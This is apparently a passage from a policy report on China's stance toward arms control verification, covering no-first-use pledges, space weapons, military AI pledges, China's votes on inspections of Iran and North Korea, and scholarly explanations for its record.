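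Launch notifications would be much easier. Acton and colleagues propose that the three countries warn each other before ballistic missile launches, missile defense tests and space launches. China is building an early-warning system that could let it fire its missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them. With such a system, it might mistake an American test for an attack. Notification would reduce this danger and needs no inspectors, because each country can watch for launches that the others failed to report. China already has such an arrangement with Russia. It would need to create a dedicated message channel with the United States, which Acton and colleagues think would be a tacit admission that transparency can have value. A notification agreement is probably the easiest result for the Shenzhen dialogue to produce, and the warning China gave before its Pacific missile test in 2024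 is a useful precedent.

Acton and colleagues also propose that China and the United States stop producing nuclear material for weapons. If China wanted to keep producing such material for civilian use, it would put all newly separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards. The proposal would limit how far China's arsenal could grow without requiring China to disclose its current size. It would require inspectors at reprocessing plants, whereas China's current safeguards agreement lets China choose which sites to list for inspection. China says its new reactors are purely civilian, so it would be awkward for China to argue that safeguards on their plutonium would endanger its security.

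## Promises without inspection: no first use, space weapons and military AI

Promises without inspection can take several forms. A country can promise to limit when it uses a weapon while remaining free to keep as many as it likes. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, the best known of its declaratory pledges, is of this kind. A treaty can also ban the deployment of a weapon without providing for verification, as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which China has joined, does for nuclear weapons in orbit. Or a treaty can ban deployment and leave verification to a later agreement, as China and Russia have proposed for space weapons.

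### No first use

China promised on the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has rarely wavered in public since. Its 2013 defense white paper omitted the pledge, and Chinese officers had to assure foreign analysts that the policy had not changed. The pledge returned in the 2015 edition.

The pledge is less clear about a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. If American conventional missiles destroyed Chinese nuclear missiles in their silos, a nuclear response would break the pledge as worded. But in 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired conventional missiles at Chinese territory. The government called this his personal opinion.

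In January 1994, China sent the other four recognized nuclear powers a draft treaty under which all five would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. None of them took it up. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs tried again in July 2024 with its *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), which lists what a treaty might contain. Each member would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another member. The treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, but a member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

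The list includes no inspections, no exchange of data and no change to how members deploy their weapons. It does not set a notice period for withdrawal either, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. Unless the final text added one, a country losing a war could withdraw and use nuclear weapons the same day. China would also accept a joint political statement, which would be even easier to abandon.

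The United States has never pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, because it wants the option of using them to defend its allies. During the Cold War, Gallagher explains, it thought it might need them to stop a larger Soviet army from overrunning Europe.

Russia did agree with China in 1994 that neither would use nuclear weapons first against the other or aim strategic missiles at it. A friendship treaty repeated both promises in 2001. Russia had dropped the Soviet Union's general no-first-use pledge in 1993, so China obtained a promise that Russia was no longer willing to make to everyone.

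The agreement about aiming is especially weak because crews can load new targets within minutes and outsiders cannot tell. China and the United States made the same promise in June 1998, and all five recognized nuclear powers did so in May 2000.

Some evidence suggests that Russia's military did not take its promise to China very seriously. In 2024, the *Financial Times* reported on leaked Russian military files from 2008 to 2014, which described an exercise in which Russia could use tactical nuclear weapons to stop a Chinese invasion. The Kremlin said it doubted the files were authentic. If they are real, Russian officers were practicing what their government had promised not to do, though armies rehearse many things they never intend to do. Nothing in the agreement would have helped China find out about such an exercise.

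### The draft space weapons treaty

China and Russia presented a draft treaty on space weapons to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008 and a revised version in 2014. Members would promise not to place any weapons in outer space and not to use or threaten force against objects there. The ban on placing weapons goes further than the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. China's State Council Information Office still describes the draft as a basis for negotiating a binding agreement.

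The draft has no verification system. It leaves the subject to a possible later protocol, without setting a deadline or describing what the protocol would contain. In a 2006 working paper, China and Russia had argued that verification would be technically difficult and expensive, and that disagreement over it could hold up the whole treaty. They suggested agreeing on the ban first and adding verification once conditions allowed.

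A ban on space weapons would be technically hard to verify. A satellite with a robotic arm could repair another satellite or break off its antenna, and it would look the same from the ground either way. Inspectors could examine every satellite before launch, but they would then see spy satellites, which the United States would want to keep secret at least as much as China would.

The United States rejected both versions. It argued that nobody could effectively verify the ban and that the draft left out ground-based weapons. A member could build and stockpile anti-satellite missiles as long as it did not fire them at anyone else's satellites. China had demonstrated such a missile in January 2007 by destroying one of its own old weather satellites, creating more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris. The United States destroyed a failing satellite of its own with a ship-launched missile in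 February 2008, the month China and Russia presented their draft.

The draft would probably also ban the interceptors that the United States wants to put in orbit for its Golden Dome missile defense program, but it would permit a weapon China already has. This imbalance gives Washington a stronger reason to object than the lack of a verification system does.

In April 2022 the United States made a declaratory pledge of its own, promising not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and asked other countries to do the same. This promise is fairly easy to check, because a destroyed satellite leaves debris that several countries can track. That December, 155 countries supported the idea in the UN General Assembly, while China, Russia and seven others voted against it. China objected that the pledge would still let countries develop, deploy and use the missiles. The United States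 had made much the same complaint about China's draft. China's vote suggests that it cared more about which weapons an agreement would limit than about whether anyone could check compliance.

The 1967 treaty has also come under strain. In 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to place in orbit, which the treaty bans. Russia denied this but vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that restated the ban, and China abstained. Since the treaty provides no way to inspect a satellite, other countries have to rely on American intelligence or Russian denials.

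### Autonomous weapons

In April 2018, China told UN talks on autonomous weapons that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its definition was very narrow. It covered only weapons that were lethal, worked without human involvement from start to finish, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and could learn to act in ways that people did not expect. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so this ban would have restricted China very little. In 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but it again defined the banned weapons narrowly.

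China's more recent statements sound broader. Its 2025 white paper says people must take ultimate responsibility and all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin repeated the point in March 2026, after reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", as TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reported. The word "relevant" leaves China a good deal of room to decide which systems count.

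China has also been selective about which statements it joins. At a 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, China and the United States declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation and later became disarmament ambassador, used the meeting to promote "human-centered" military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

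A ban on autonomous weapons would be very hard to verify even if governments agreed on a definition. The only difference between a drone that needs an operator's permission to fire and one that doesn't may be software, which the owner could change overnight.

### Human control of military decisions

In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*, this was the two countries' first agreement on the issue, and China had previously resisted saying so publicly. The Biden administration had set a similar rule for itself in October.

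China's leaders may simply have been reluctant because they were unwilling to discuss nuclear weapons on American terms. Their reluctance probably did not come from a wish to automate launches. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a highly centralized nuclear command that strictly follows the orders of the Central Military Commission, and leaders who insist on that much control have little reason to let a machine decide whether to launch.

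Two years later, the United States announced what sounded like a much wider promise. Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same interview he described a narrower rule covering only "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A system that automatically shoots down incoming drones would violate the broader rule but probably not the narrower one.

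China's account of the meeting differs from both. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's own proposal and does not mention military decisions. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, since China's defense ministry had already called for human control of weapons. But a government trying to hold China to the agreement would have trouble finding a Chinese text to quote.

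Neither country announced a way to check the promise. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel might help them ask each other questions after an incident.

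Satellites can photograph a missile launcher leaving its base, but they cannot show whether an officer or a computer program approved a strike. Even complete records could be misleading, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target picked by software can exercise little judgment. Both governments have strong reasons of their own to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. The temptation to break a promise of human control is much greater in conventional fighting, where the faster side may win.

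### Do pledges change what armed forces do?

According to Gallagher, American officials have traditionally seen no-first-use pledges as propaganda and compared confidence-building measures more generally to "arms control junk food", because intentions can change much faster than weapons. The Soviet Union's 1982 no-first-use pledge supports their view. The Soviet military did not change its plans or training to match the pledge, so relying on it would have been a mistake.

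China's behavior has matched its words better. Gallagher writes that Chinese planners prioritized defeating an invasion with conventional forces and that Chinese leaders ruled out using nuclear threats to deter non-nuclear attacks. China's missile units have also long trained to shelter during a nuclear attack and fire back afterwards. After decades of such training, a leader who suddenly wanted to strike first might find the plans and procedures for it poor. A pledge can also shape what other countries expect, and breaking one it has repeated for more than 60 years would do China serious diplomatic harm.

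But for most of that time, China gave up little by keeping the pledge. It had few missiles, many of them slow to prepare for launch, and using them first against a superpower would have been close to suicidal. China now has an estimated 620 warheads and more ways to use them, so its past restraint is weaker evidence of what it would do in a future war.

Outsiders can partly check the pledge by watching how China deploys its nuclear forces. The table lists some signs they could look for.

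| Sign | Would fit the pledge | Would cast doubt on it | How visible it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert level | Most launchers stay at their bases in peacetime | Many missiles are always ready to fire | Launcher movements are partly visible, readiness much less so |
| Warhead storage | Warheads stay apart from missiles | Warheads sit on missiles in peacetime | Poorly visible, especially in silos |
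| Training | Units practice firing after an attack | Units practice using nuclear weapons first | Mostly known through secret intelligence |
| Weapon types | Weapons suited to retaliation | Many low-yield warheads for battlefield use | Missile types are visible, yields are not |

According to the foreign ministry, the Central Military Commission would raise China's alert level from its usual "moderate" state if the country came under a nuclear threat, even before an attack. This is reasonable preparation for retaliation, but it would also be necessary before a large first strike. The alert level is therefore least useful as a sign of China's intentions in a crisis, when other governments would most want to know whether its no-first-use pledge still held.

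Warhead storage is better evidence of no first use. If Kristensen and colleagues are right that only about 34 Chinese warheads are on missiles, China could not launch a large surprise attack on the United States, which has 400 land-based missiles in silos and submarines at sea. China would first have to move hundreds of warheads out of storage, and American intelligence would have a good chance of noticing. However, the estimate could be wrong, because satellites cannot show whether a missile inside a closed silo carries a warhead. If China filled more of its silos, the estimate would become harder to check.

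Outsiders can also learn more from warhead storage about a massive first strike than about a small one, although the small one is probably the more realistic danger. If China were losing a war over Taiwan, its leaders might consider firing one or two nuclear weapons at a military target. Moving a couple of nuclear warheads to a base for the DF-26, a missile that also carries conventional warheads, might attract little attention. The no-first-use pledge seems fairly credible as a description of peacetime policy, but there is much less evidence about whether China would keep it if it were losing a war.

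China's new early-warning system could lead it to use nuclear weapons first by mistake, if it fired in response to a false alarm. Keeping warheads off missiles protects against this, but it would also defeat much of the system's purpose.

A small amount of inspection could make the pledge more believable. China could let visitors choose a few missiles and use neutron detectors to confirm that they carried no nuclear warheads. But the visitors would also learn whether the silos they chose held missiles.

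## China's support for inspecting Iran and North Korea

China has backed far more intrusive inspection of Iran and North Korea than it accepts for its own nuclear program. It voted for the 2015 deal that put Iran's centrifuge workshops under surveillance, and it chaired the talks that brought inspectors back to North Korea in 2007. It has been much less willing to punish either country for keeping inspectors out. The table lists China's main votes at the UN Security Council and on the IAEA's 35-member board.

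| Date | Body | Measure | China's vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1993 | IAEA board | Report North Korea to the Security Council | Against |
| May 1993 | Security Council | Urge North Korea to honor its safeguards agreement | Abstained |
| February 2003 | IAEA board | Report North Korea again | For |
| September 2005 | IAEA board | Find Iran in non-compliance | Abstained |
| February 2006 | IAEA board | Report Iran to the Security Council | For |
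| 2006 to 2010 | Security Council | Four rounds of sanctions on Iran | For |
| 2006 to 2017 | Security Council | Repeated sanctions on North Korea | For |
| 2009 to 2023 | Security Council | Create and renew a panel to monitor those sanctions | For |
| July 2015 | Security Council | Endorse the Iran deal | For |
| June 2020 | IAEA board | Call on Iran to admit inspectors to two sites | Against |
| May 2022 | Security Council | Further sanctions on North Korea | Veto |
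| March 2024 | Security Council | Renew the North Korea panel | Abstained |
| September 2026 | IAEA board | Report Iran to the Security Council again | Against |
| September 2026 | Security Council | Extend a similar panel for Iran | Veto |

### How the 2015 Iran deal worked

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, so it must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In 2002 an opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran, and years of sanctions and negotiations followed. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran accepted limits on how much uranium it could enrich.

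The inspection terms had three parts, the first of which was continuous monitoring. For 15 years, inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz every day, and instruments there would measure enrichment as it happened. For 20 years, the IAEA would monitor the workshops that made key centrifuge parts, and for 25 years it would track uranium from the mines and mills. To run a secret program, Iran would have needed a second supply of both uranium and centrifuges.

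The second part was the Additional Protocol, which Iran agreed to apply before ratifying it. Iran's was the full version for states without nuclear weapons, which is broader than China's. Inspectors normally had to give 24 hours' notice of a visit, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they were already visiting.

The third part dealt with suspicious places that Iran did not want to open, which might include military bases. It worked as follows:

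1. The IAEA told Iran what it suspected and asked for an explanation. The deal set no deadline for this exchange.
2. If the explanation was not good enough, the IAEA asked for access. Iran could propose another way to settle the matter, and the two had 14 days to agree.
3. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight parties had seven days to advise on what Iran must do, by consensus or by at least five votes.
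4. Iran then had three days to comply.

These steps add up to 24 days. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had the five votes needed to demand access over the objections of Iran, Russia and China. Under the two-thirds rule that China had wanted for the test ban treaty, they would have needed a sixth. China therefore accepted less protection against unwanted inspections for Iran than it had sought for itself. However, five of eight votes is a slightly larger share than the 30 of 51 that China eventually agreed to in the test ban treaty.

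American critics said that 24 days would give Iran time to remove evidence. That is probably true for evidence of computer simulations or small explosives experiments, but uranium is much harder to remove. In early 2019, inspectors found uranium particles at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, months after Iran had emptied it. The parties never used the commission's vote, so nobody knows whether Iran would have obeyed it.

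China's State Council Information Office says that China "facilitated the conclusion" of the Iran nuclear deal. China's most concrete contribution was to lead, jointly with the United States, the group that was to redesign the unfinished reactor at Arak. The reactor could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year, and the redesign was meant to reduce that amount greatly. There is little public evidence that China shaped the inspection terms, which mattered most to the Americans and Europeans. But it voted for them, and it had good reason to want the deal to work, because the deal removed sanctions that had obstructed its trade with Iran.

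### The return of UN sanctions in 2025

Under the deal's unusual enforcement rule, any party could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. This "snapback" was an extreme kind of red light rule, because a single permanent member could ensure that the sanctions returned. China had agreed to this rule in 2015, so it could not use its own veto to protect Iran.

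President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the enrichment limits in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. China and Russia tried to delay it by six months, but only Pakistan and Algeria voted with them, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

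China maintains that the UN sanctions on Iran did not return. The resolution endorsing the nuclear deal was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and Fu Cong, now China's ambassador to the UN, said that it had expired and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026). This argument holds only if the snapback of sanctions three weeks earlier was invalid. China argued that it was invalid because the Europeans had not followed the deal's dispute procedure or delivered the economic benefits they promised, and because the United States had broken the deal first.

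The last point is fair, but snapback was meant to stop Iran's friends on the Council from blocking sanctions, and it could not have done that if they could cancel it by disputing whether the complaint was valid.

### Inspections in Iran since the bombing

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA soon afterwards. The two countries attacked again in February 2026, starting a war. Iran still admits inspectors to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) puts Iran's last known stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not been able to check the stock since the first attack.

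On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against. Li Song, China's ambassador to the agency, called the strikes "the root cause" of the breakdown in cooperation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026). He thought referring the issue to the Council would lead nowhere and that the priority was to return to negotiations, which had produced a US-Iranian memorandum in June.

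Li's explanation fits the bombed sites but not the whole dispute, because China's opposition to pressing Iran began at least five years before the bombing. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, the board found Iran in non-compliance for not cooperating with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. China opposed that finding. It had also voted against a milder resolution in June 2020 that asked Iran to admit inspectors to two places under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was still applying then. Iran let them in about two months later, after talks with the IAEA's director.

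In November 2026, China, Russia and Iran set three conditions for full inspections to resume: an end to the attacks, "the removal of all threats of renewed aggression", and credible assurances that neither will happen again. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, but its article *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026) takes this wording from the joint statement. The next day, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and demanded access, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

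The conditions are very hard to meet, since no American or Israeli government is likely to promise never to threaten Iran again. They also go beyond the practical problem of getting inspectors safely into damaged buildings, for which Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure in Cairo in September 2025. Iran abandoned that procedure within months.

Iran has reason to worry about more than safety. A report on which equipment survived and where the uranium is could help the United States and Israel choose targets for the next attack. Chinese scholars have long used the same argument to defend secrecy about China's warheads. The argument is more persuasive for Iran, which has just been bombed twice, but Iran, unlike China, is obliged to account for its nuclear material. Some of Iran's refusals to allow access are also hard to justify on any grounds. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with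 IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) mentions an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let inspectors visit.

### North Korea from 1993 to 2009

North Korea was the first country to put China in this position. In 1992, samples that IAEA inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency then asked for a special inspection, its version of a challenge inspection, at two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. It supported the request with American satellite photographs, the kind of evidence China would soon resist in the test ban talks. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

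China voted against reporting North Korea to the Security Council, then abstained on a resolution that contained no penalties. It argued that North Korea should settle the matter in talks with the IAEA, the United States and South Korea. Talks produced a deal in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium program and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but the deal postponed the special inspection for years. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December.

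This time China voted to report North Korea to the Council, though it did not want the Council to act. Instead, it hosted talks in Beijing from August 2003 with both Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. At these six-party talks in September 2005, North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons and return to IAEA safeguards, but it tested its first nuclear device a year later.

China's biggest success came in February 2007, when the six governments agreed that North Korea would close Yongbyon and readmit inspectors in exchange for fuel oil. A team of ten arrived in July and confirmed that North Korea had shut down the reactor and related plants. The inspectors could verify that a few known buildings were idle, but they had no right to look elsewhere. In November 2010, North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon. He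 thought it was too advanced to have been started after the inspectors left.

The talks broke down over how far verification should go. In July 2008, the parties agreed that experts could visit facilities, read documents and interview technical staff. The United States also wanted to take samples, which could show how much plutonium North Korea had made. China circulated a compromise text in December, but North Korea would not commit to sampling in writing. It is unclear how hard China pressed North Korea to do so. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009, after the Security Council criticized a rocket launch, and none have returned.

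### Cargo searches and sanctions monitors

After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, China voted for sanctions but objected to part of the resolution. The text called on countries to cooperate in stopping illegal trade, including by searching cargo going to and from North Korea. Wang Guangya, China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council that China did not approve of such searches. Within days, however, journalists saw Chinese customs officers checking trucks at the border. Wang explained that China would inspect goods but would not intercept ships.

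China's support depended on who did the searching and where. China had been forced to accept a search of its cargo ship *Yinhe* in 1993, and it never joined the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to stop shipments of weapons materials. The resolution it supported in 2009 still required a foreign navy to get the flag state's consent before boarding a ship on the high seas. In 2016, China voted to require every country to search all North Korean cargo passing through its territory. Since most of North Korea's trade goes through China, much of this work fell to Chinese officials. China was willing to do a great deal of inspecting if its own officers carried it out, though foreigners could not easily tell how thorough they were.

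The 2009 resolution also set up a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. Such panels have no right to enter a country without permission. They rely on satellite images, shipping records and information from governments, and they publish what they find. The North Korea panel included a Chinese member, but its reports became awkward for China because they described smuggling in Chinese waters.

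In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended the panel's work. China abstained rather than vote for renewal. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later formed their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate and does not include China.

China went further over Iran. On 17 September 2026, it joined Russia in vetoing an American proposal to extend the Iran panel for a year. China had voted to create that panel in 2010. Eleven Security Council members voted in favor of the extension, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The veto had little immediate effect because snapback had revived the panel only on paper and its members had never been approved, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador,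 said the two countries wanted to hide their own dealings with Iran. She had some grounds for saying so, because in 2025 the United States sanctioned Chinese companies that it accused of supplying ingredients for Iranian missile fuel. But China could hardly have voted for the panel without admitting that snapback was valid.

### Silence on denuclearization

For decades, Chinese officials routinely listed a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons among their goals. The 2025 white paper omits this goal and mentions only peace, stability and a political solution. When Xi visited Pyongyang in June 2026, Chinese and North Korean state media wrote thousands of words about the summit without mentioning nuclear weapons, as ABC News' *Chinese President Xi's silence on nuclear arms is a gift* (2026) noted.

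The same thing happened when Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, visited Beijing in December. Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026) quotes Xi promising "firm support" for Kim's leadership and calling on both countries to safeguard their "respective strategic interests". When asked whether Xi and Kim had discussed denuclearization, China's foreign ministry said that it had no further information and that its position had not changed.

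China seems to be telling Washington something different. The US State Department said Xi and Trump reaffirmed the goal of denuclearizing North Korea when they met in Beijing in May, according to Yonhap's *US State Dep't repeats Trump, Xi's shared goal of denuclearizing N. Korea* (2026). Fan (2026), in *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?*, suggests that China is playing the issue down because pressure would probably only sour relations with North Korea.

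The Asian Age's *South Korea Says China Still Rejects North Korea as Nuclear Weapons State* (2026) reported that a South Korean presidential official also doubted that China had accepted North Korea as a nuclear power, since that would encourage a regional arms race. But the official warned that a long silence could look like "tacit acceptance". South Korea has an interest in believing that China's policy has not changed. China no longer publicly asks North Korea to disarm, so it is not going to press North Korea to readmit inspectors.

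### Is this a double standard?

China has a simple legal defense for supporting inspections of Iran and North Korea that it would refuse at home: its treaty obligations are different. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check. North Korea made the same promise and broke it before leaving the treaty. China joined as a recognized nuclear power and never promised either thing. The United States, Russia, Britain and France benefit from the same inequality. China refused to sign the treaty in 1968 because of that inequality, which makes its current position a little awkward but not hypocritical.

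China's strictness varies with the country under inspection, which the legal answer does not explain. Australia plans to acquire submarines with American and British help, and their reactors will contain weapons-grade uranium. China's State Council Information Office wants all the IAEA's members to discuss how to safeguard the uranium and to decide by consensus, which would give China a veto. Yet China opposes even reporting Iran to the Security Council, although Iran has refused many inspections and Australia has refused none.

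The United States is no more consistent. It demands access to every Iranian site but does not press Israel, which never joined the treaty, to open its reactor at Dimona to inspectors. It also abandoned the most intrusive inspection arrangement Iran has ever accepted while the arrangement was working. China's complaints about Western double standards are therefore partly right, but they do little to justify China's own double standards.

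China's defenders could say that it follows a simpler rule of supporting inspections that the inspected country agrees to and opposing forced ones. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that countries should deal with proliferation "through dialogue and international cooperation". The rule fits the 2007 agreement and the 2015 deal well, but it fits China's votes for sanctions between 2006 and 2017 less well, though China usually worked to weaken those sanctions first and presented them as a way to restart talks.

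The rule also works poorly for countries that agree to inspections and then change their minds. Iran consented to safeguards in the 1970s, and its agreement has no clause that lets it keep inspectors out until its enemies stop threatening it. By supporting such conditions, China acts as if a government can withdraw its consent while remaining in the treaty. Inspections on that basis would work only as long as the inspected country wanted them to.

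China's behavior is weaker evidence of whether it thinks intrusive inspection is effective. It cited the IAEA's findings of Iranian compliance when it argued against the American withdrawal in 2018, so it evidently found them useful. It also agreed that five Western votes could require Iran to open a military base to inspectors. But neither position required China to give anything up, and it might have accepted almost any inspection terms that prevented a war and protected its oil supply. When inspectors' findings pointed to cheating, as they did in North Korea in 1993 and in Iran from 2020, China voted against acting on them. The main exceptions came between 2003 and 2010, when its relations with Washington were much better than they are now.

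## Competing explanations of the record

China has let inspectors into hundreds of chemical plants, disputed who could send them to its nuclear test site, and never let them count its warheads. Scholars have five main explanations for this record, and each suggests a different way to get China to accept more intrusive verification. If China is secretive because it is weak, it should open up as it grows stronger. If it fears spies, improved managed access should help. If it worries about its reputation, it should respond to isolation. If its government is divided, its position may change when a different ministry prevails. If it has a different idea of what arms control is for, it may not change its position much until the United States does.

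### What each explanation predicts

Many Chinese scholars explain the record by China's military weakness. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, argues that China, as the weaker side, developed its own arms control tradition, which protects military modernization, puts building weapons ahead of reassuring rivals, and keeps much secret. Wu traces this tradition partly to the test bans, which looked to Beijing like rules the superpowers had written for everyone else after finishing their own tests. If this explanation is right, we would expect China to hide anything a stronger enemy could destroy, resist limits until it has caught up, and relax once its forces are safe.

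If fear of espionage and concern for sovereignty are the main explanations for China's record, China would be expected to resist foreigners who can choose where to go, especially Americans, however strong its own forces are. According to Gallagher, Chinese officers in the military exchanges of the 1990s assumed that the Americans wanted to collect intelligence. They also thought it would be dangerous and embarrassing for a much weaker country to reveal as much as the Americans did. Some American experts thought these reasons were partly true but hid a basic reluctance to let foreigners examine the Chinese military at all.

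In *Social States*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examines why a state might cooperate against its material interests. Its diplomats may copy what other countries do (mimicking), seek approval and avoid criticism (social influence), or come to share the others' beliefs (persuasion). The reputation explanation is based on social influence, and predicts that China will give way when it would otherwise be nearly alone in its position, and resist when other states share that position.

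Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), describe a rivalry within the Chinese government, drawing partly on interviews with Chinese officials. In their account, the foreign ministry worried about China's standing abroad, while the armed forces and weapons laboratories worried about losing capabilities. If this rivalry drives policy, China should be most open where the diplomats are in charge.

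Gallagher thinks the United States and China disagree about what arms control is for, with American officials mostly wanting verified numerical limits and Chinese officials preferring declared intentions and self-restraint. The Americans expected trust to grow out of practical cooperation, but the Chinese wanted to agree on general principles first. The 2025 white paper, as printed by China Daily, fits this description because it calls China's "stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy" the country's greatest contribution to nuclear arms control. Gallagher's explanation predicts that China will accept binding limits when its leaders believe the other nuclear powers are starting to share their view.

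### How well they fit five cases

The judgments in this table are rough, and a supporter of any one explanation would dispute some of them.

| Explanation | Chemical plants | Test ban | Biological protocol | Warhead secrecy | Border troops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakness | Says little | Partly succeeds: explains the late tests but not the signature | Says little | Partly succeeds: worked better for 200 warheads than for 620 | Partly succeeds: strategic missiles stay out, but Russia gets troop figures |
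| Espionage and sovereignty | Fails as a general rule | Succeeds: the fight over votes | Succeeds: China wanted visits to need consent | Partly succeeds: China once showed Americans its weapons laboratories | Partly succeeds: foreign officers come, but only from friendly neighbors |
| Reputation | Succeeds: China joined with the first group | Succeeds: China signed rather than stand alone | Partly succeeds: China backs a protocol but refused the second COVID-19 study | Fails: decades of criticism changed little | Fails: hardly anyone is watching |
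| Internal rivalry | Partly succeeds: civilian industry receives most visits | Succeeds: the foreign ministry won a real dispute | No evidence | Partly succeeds: the military holds the figures, but any dispute is invisible | Fails: the army itself hosts the inspectors |
| Different idea of arms control | Partly succeeds: the treaty binds everyone, but with detailed checks | Partly succeeds: explains the signature but not the haggling over votes | Partly succeeds: China wants a treaty but leaves the checks vague | Succeeds: China offers no first use instead of numbers | Partly succeeds: better relations came first, but the terms are numerical limits |

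Several of the successful predictions are weak evidence because more than one explanation makes them. For example, weakness, fear of spies and a preference for pledges would all lead China to hide its warhead numbers.

### Why China admits some inspectors and not others

China has accepted more than 700 chemical inspections, which rules out a general aversion to inspectors. It could still mainly fear espionage, since a pesticide factory has few military secrets. But China also accepted challenge inspections that could reach its military bases, under the kind of red light rule it later refused in the test ban talks. It may have accepted the rule because it had less power to change the chemical convention. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, the test ban talks were the first major disarmament negotiations in which China took part from beginning to end, and the first in which it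 had great influence as a nuclear power.

China's fear of spies also seems to vary, since it knowingly let American intelligence officers tour its weapons facilities in the 1980s and 1990s. In Li and Zhao, Wu attributes this to trust between the two governments, which is plausible for the early 1980s but less so for the Lop Nur visit of June 1990, a year after the Tiananmen killings led Washington to suspend military contacts. Personal ties between scientists may have mattered as much as trust between governments.

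Concerns about sovereignty can stop China from cooperating even when secrecy is not at issue. In the 1990s, China reported its arms imports and exports to a UN register every year until it submitted nothing for 1997 and 1998. Secrecy was unlikely to be the reason, since the register has no inspectors and China had already published several years of figures. China was protesting that the United States had listed American arms exports to Taiwan, which treated Taiwan as a country. An inspection agreement that treated Taiwan the same way could fail over that alone, however well it protected military secrets.

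### Why secrecy has outlasted weakness

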